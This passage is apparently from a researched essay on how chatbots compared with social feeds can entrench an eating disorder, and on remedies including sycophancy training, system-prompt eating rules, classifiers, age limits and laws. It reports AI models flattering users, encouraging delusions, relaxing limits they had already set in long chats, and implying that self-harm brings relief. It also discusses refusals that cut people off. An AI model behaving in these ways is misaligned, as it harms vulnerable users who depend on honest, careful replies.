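A private chat leaves no public record. Researchers can send their own messages to the same model, but the replies Nora gets may depend on her app's instructions, her stored profile and weeks of earlier conversation. To see those replies, researchers need her logs. She may be less willing to donate them than her viewing history, because they contain her confessions and her complaints about her mother. Moore and colleagues' study of delusional conversations had logs from only 19 people.

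Chat logs are much more informative than viewing histories, when researchers can get them. A viewing history shows that Nora watched a clip to the end but not what she thought of it. Her chat log shows what she believed before a reply, the reply and what she wrote next. *Technological folie à deux* calls on companies to share analyses of conversations that protect users' privacy, which would give researchers some of this information. OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in crisis are a first step toward that.

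### Products that combine chat and feed

Some systems now fall between the two. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for language models, includes an emerging use of social media in which people tag an AI under a post and tell it to show them more or less of a subject. Nora could write that she wants fewer dieting videos, even though she always watches them. If the software gave that instruction more weight than her watch time, it would correct one of the feed's worst mistakes.

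In the same tests, models also have to recommend posts that serve a "deeper inferred motivation" instead of a stated interest. Nora could benefit if a model inferred that she was lonely and helped her find company. But the model could also infer that she wanted to feel in control and recommend more videos about discipline, despite her request.

Generated video could let a feed work without other people's posts. A company could use software to make clips for Nora alone, each with a presenter who seems to be a stranger with her problem. The clips would fit her life as closely as a chatbot's replies, but would seem to come from many independent people, as posts in a feed do. Outsiders would also find this feed harder to study because the clips would not be public.

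Memory makes chatbots more like feeds, because an assistant that remembers Nora can adapt to her over months. *My Ego Chamber Is Bigger than Yours* (2026) argues that someone who deliberately builds an assistant with extensive memory for their own intellectual work has something closer to a trained research assistant than to a recommendation algorithm. That may be true of a scholar who knows what the assistant stores and why, but Nora didn't deliberately build hers, and its notes may preserve a belief she would be better off without.

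Companies can also pass information between the two products. According to Brady and Finkel, Meta already uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target advertisements across its platforms. In a combined system, a worry that Nora typed only to a chatbot could affect which advertisements or videos she saw the next morning. She might take them as a sign that other people thought as she did, without knowing that she was seeing them because of what she had typed.

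## Do the remedies for communities and feeds work for chatbots?

Platforms try to limit the harm from communities and feeds by banning groups, blocking searches, encouraging critics, ranking posts lower and letting users reset their feeds. Most of these remedies act on other members, a collection of posts or an audience, none of which exist in Nora's private chat.

### Borrowed remedies

A company can ban a persona that promotes eating disorders much as Reddit banned pro-anorexia forums, because someone wrote the persona and listed it for others to find. The writer may then rebuild it on a template website, just as new communities appeared after Reddit's ban. Nora chats with a general assistant, so the company has no group to ban. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit promoting eating disorders, but Nora isn't promoting hers to anyone, and closing her account would punish the person the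 rule should protect.

Blocking searches, as TikTok does, has a closer counterpart in chatbots, which can also refuse a request and offer a helpline. But Nora can describe her plan in ordinary words that no list of blocked terms would include, so the company needs software that recognises what she means, and that software will sometimes be wrong.

Outside critics can't enter a private chat, so any counter-speech has to come from the chatbot. That leaves the company to decide how much criticism Nora hears, even though it has an interest in her coming back.

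Lowering a post's rank works because a feed has thousands of posts and can move one far down without deleting it. A chatbot shows Nora only one reply, so it can't move that reply down a list. The nearest equivalent happens during training, when a program scores possible replies. In the earlier example, the agreeing reply scored 0.4 points higher because raters slightly preferred agreement. If a developer took one point off every agreeing reply, that reply would be 0.6 points behind, and a chatbot trained only to get the highest score would never agree, even when Nora was right. The penalty has to depend on whether the agreement is warranted, which is much harder to score than agreement itself.

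A chatbot is easier to reset than a feed. It took dozens of videos to clear an old interest from YouTube's recommendations, but Nora can delete her chatbot's stored notes and open a new conversation within a minute. However, her first message may state the same belief, which is enough for a sycophantic chatbot to start agreeing again. A reset could also make her less safe if the deleted notes included her treatment for anorexia.

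### Training a chatbot to disagree

In December 2025 Anthropic described how it tests for sycophancy. One Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, and another grades the transcript. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

The models did much worse when they had to continue a conversation that an older model had begun. Anthropic tested this on real conversations that people had shared as feedback. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The new model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. Still, the result fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's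 own earlier messages have the strongest influence on its later ones. If Nora's app moves her to a better model, she may not benefit until she starts a new chat.

Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, sometimes more than users would like. The company had toned this down in Opus. Developers can therefore make a chatbot more willing to disagree, but some people will enjoy it less.

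OpenAI retrained ChatGPT in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians also compared over 1,800 replies to difficult messages and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the size of the improvement depends partly on who was judging. Diel and colleagues cite early independent analyses that still found risks after the update.

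Eating disorders were not among the three areas. The work on emotional reliance comes closest to Nora's case, because OpenAI taught the model to encourage contact with other people when someone says they prefer talking to AI. That might help if Nora is withdrawing from her friends, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the chatbot from praising her plan.

### Recognising disordered eating

Anthropic publishes the instructions that Claude receives before each conversation in its apps, and they include specific rules on eating. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude that once someone shows signs of disordered eating, it should give no precise numbers, targets or step-by-step plans for diet or exercise in the rest of the conversation, even when the figures would support a healthier goal or a warning. The rule helps only if the model detects the signs.

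The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, shows how much such instructions can matter. Anthropic tested the model both without them and with the ones used in its own app:

| Test | Without the app's instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating, one risky message: harmless replies | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| Suicide and self-harm, one risky message: harmless replies | 99.3% | 100% |
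| Suicide and self-harm, long conversation: appropriate responses | 60% | 94% |

On disordered eating, the instructions cut harmful replies from about one in 23 to one in 175, and the model refused none of the harmless questions about nutrition, body image and recovery. But an outside company that builds a companion chatbot on Claude writes its own instructions. Unless it includes similar rules, its users may get harmful replies at a rate closer to one in 23.

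The long-conversation result has a wide margin of error, 14 points either way without the instructions. Opus 4.5 scored 86% on Anthropic's long-conversation test in 2025, also without the instructions, but the company regularly changes its tests, so the newer models' lower score doesn't establish that they are worse. It does show that a model can score nearly perfectly on single messages and still have a serious weakness in long conversations.

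Anthropic gives no percentage for long conversations about disordered eating. Its policy experts instead read such conversations and found that when a user described restricting food, Claude still tended to calculate figures, mostly to persuade the user to eat more. On other subjects too, they saw the model relax a limit it had already set. Nora's nightly chats are long and familiar, so she most needs evidence about long conversations, which is also the kind in shortest supply.

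Companies can also use a classifier, a separate program that scans the conversation for signs of risk. Anthropic uses one in Claude's app to look for talk of suicide and self-harm and display a banner with sources of help. A classifier for disordered eating would have to tell Nora's discipline from an ordinary diet. Suppose 10,000 people ask about dieting and 500 of them have an eating disorder. A classifier that catches 80% of those 500 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 400 people who are ill and 950 who aren't. Refusing to talk to all 1,350 would be a poor response, but leaving out numbers and asking how they feel about food would inconvenience the healthy ones very little.

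Warning signs can also be spread over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and the company keeps them for a limited time, separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these percentages don't show how many unsafe replies remain. The summaries don't yet cover eating disorders, although they seem well suited to a disorder that someone reveals a little at a time.

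### Limits on personas, ages and time

Character.AI went further than changing its replies, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited these users to two hours a day, with further cuts to follow, and introduced a system to estimate users' ages. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the change affected about a tenth of Character.AI's 20 million users.

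The company said it was responding partly to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This implies that the conversation itself could be harmful, even if filters removed all dangerous information. But Futurism points out that the announcement cited no internal safety research. The ban is evidence of how worried the company was about teenagers, or about lawsuits, but not that such chats harm teenagers.

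Under-18s on Character.AI can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The company has therefore moved its younger users from something like a companion towards something more like a feed. Researchers could study the effects of this change by comparing 17-year-olds who lost the chats with 18-year-olds who kept them, although the older group could differ in other ways.

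Age limits depend on knowing who is a child. Anthropic requires users of Claude's app to confirm that they are adults and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how Character.AI would check ages and about chatbot harms more generally. Even a perfect age check would still let Nora use the chatbot if she is a 19-year-old student.

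A milder option is to limit certain personas. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT more cautious about sexual, romantic or violent role-play, without letting parents read the conversations. Bélisle-Pipon would restrict words such as "coach" and "confidant" in marketing, and have chatbots state at high-risk moments that they are not human. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with labels suggests that the reminder alone may do little.

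Break reminders are easy to add, and OpenAI shows them during long sessions, but it hasn't reported their effect separately from that of its other changes. Bélisle-Pipon proposes firmer "circuit breakers", such as a cap on messages over 48 hours, for people who spend ten or more hours a day with a chatbot. A forced pause could interrupt the kind of spiral Allan Brooks described, but it wouldn't affect Nora if she chats for 20 minutes before bed, however many nights she does it.

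### Handing someone over to a person

Referral is the only safeguard that puts Nora in contact with another person, if she accepts it. Anthropic's banner uses a directory of helplines covering more than 170 countries. Claude is also instructed to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, which no longer exists. If a chatbot gave Nora the old number, she would reach no one when she finally decided to call.

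Referrals help only if they appear reliably. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes an independent test by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, showed its suicide alerts inconsistently, even when the test messages described specific plans for self-harm. Signs of an eating disorder are usually less obvious than such plans.

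These tests measure whether the help appears on the screen, not whether the user called, got an answer or received treatment. A worried friend who goes with Nora to the doctor is doing much more than showing her a phone number.

### California's laws

California has gone furthest in writing such safeguards into law. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

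Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight*. Operators must also file annual reports from July 2027. But the required protocol covers suicide and self-harm, and a court might have to decide whether self-starvation counts as self-harm. A companion that praised Nora's restraint without mentioning self-harm could comply with the protocol and still make her illness harder to recover from.

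The break rule gives companies a reason not to find out who is a child, because it applies only to users they know are minors. "Adam's Law", or SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, addresses this by requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI took part in the negotiations. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law could set a national standard.

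Newsom signed it as part of a larger package on children's safety online. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the package limits chatbot sessions. For feeds, legislators instead barred social media companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. Removing personalisation would be hard to do for chatbots, because a feed can still show popular posts without it, but a chatbot's replies have to depend on what its user types.

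Other states have pressured companies without passing new laws. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that in December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards to "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter creates no new duty, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws. They also named sycophancy itself as a problem, which California's protocol on self-harm does not.

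### Who is responsible for the words?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If Nora sued her video app over a dieting clip, the company could answer that a stranger had made it.

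Her lawyers would then have to argue that the harm came from the company's own conduct in choosing the clip. American courts disagree about this argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok over a dangerous challenge in a video the app had recommended to her daughter, because it considered the recommendation TikTok's own expression. Other appeals courts have held that Section 230 covers recommendations too.

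A chatbot's words to Nora come from a model the company built, not from another person's post, so the defence that someone else provided the information looks much weaker. The company might still argue that Nora's prompts shaped the reply or, on Character.AI, that another user wrote the persona. That argument would be strongest for the persona's published description and weakest for a new sentence about Nora's dinner.

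Companies have other defences, including free speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on either question.

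Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, and seven more suits followed in November 2025. In Bélisle-Pipon's summary, four of the seven concern suicides, three concern delusions and none concerns an eating disorder. No court had decided them when he published in March 2026. Even if judges reject the companies' defences, the families must still show that the chatbot caused the harm. Chat logs may help them, but a log from Nora would also show that she already held her belief when she started the conversation.

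European rules similarly distinguish posts from generated text. The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. The largest must assess risks to users' well-being and offer a version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling. A private chat doesn't spread anyone's posts, so these rules fit it badly. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It is unclear whether ordinary sycophancy could count as manipulation, since a chatbot may flatter Nora even if nobody designed it to mislead her.

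The division isn't complete, because OpenAI offers European users a form for reporting harmful content under the Digital Services Act. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used the form to report replies from conversations about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of the 20 reports, though a small test by a campaigning group can't establish how it usually handles them. A more basic problem is that only Nora can report the praise in her chat, and she wanted it, whereas any visitor to a public forum can report a post that shocks them.

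### The risk of cutting people off

The main objection to strict safeguards is that they can take support away from people who have little of it. Researchers have raised the same concern about moderating communities. If Nora admits for the first time that she is afraid to eat, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss the subject, she may conclude that the forum was right about outsiders. She may also leave her fear out next time, which would make her illness harder to detect.

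The objection is weaker against safeguards that change the answer instead of ending the conversation. In 2025 OpenAI described a training method called "safe completions", in which the model gives a partial or general answer where full detail could be unsafe. Nora could then learn why restriction is dangerous without getting a plan for it. It is also encouraging that Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless questions in Anthropic's test, though many of Nora's messages would fall between harmless and risky.

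Bélisle-Pipon notes that the lawsuits contrast ChatGPT's strict refusals to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics with its weaker safeguards on self-harm, and he calls for equally categorical refusals on self-harm and violence. Refusing makes sense when a user asks for methods, because the information is dangerous however sympathetically the chatbot gives it, but it makes less sense when a user confesses shame, because there is no request to refuse.

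Clinicians have a better response to the confession, which is to pair validation with challenge. The chatbot could tell Nora that the evening sounds painful, say plainly that skipping meals tomorrow will make things worse, and ask whom she could eat breakfast with. Under its instructions, Claude should follow the same principle with people who may be losing touch with reality, validating their emotions "without validating false beliefs". It should also avoid repeating someone's distress back to them in a way that amplifies it.

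Even a company that has written this down can find it difficult to put into practice. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm was a useful way to cope, by acknowledging the relief it can bring. It also sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. The same replies discouraged self-harm and recommended human support, so someone rating each reply as a whole could easily have marked it "safe" and missed these remarks. Anthropic changed the app's instructions before launch, but this only partly solved the problem.

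Unlike a chatbot, a therapist who challenges Nora also has a relationship with her that can survive an argument. Nora might be angry with her therapist and still keep the next appointment. If a chatbot annoys her, she can replace it within a minute, and the replacement may be a persona that someone wrote to agree with her.
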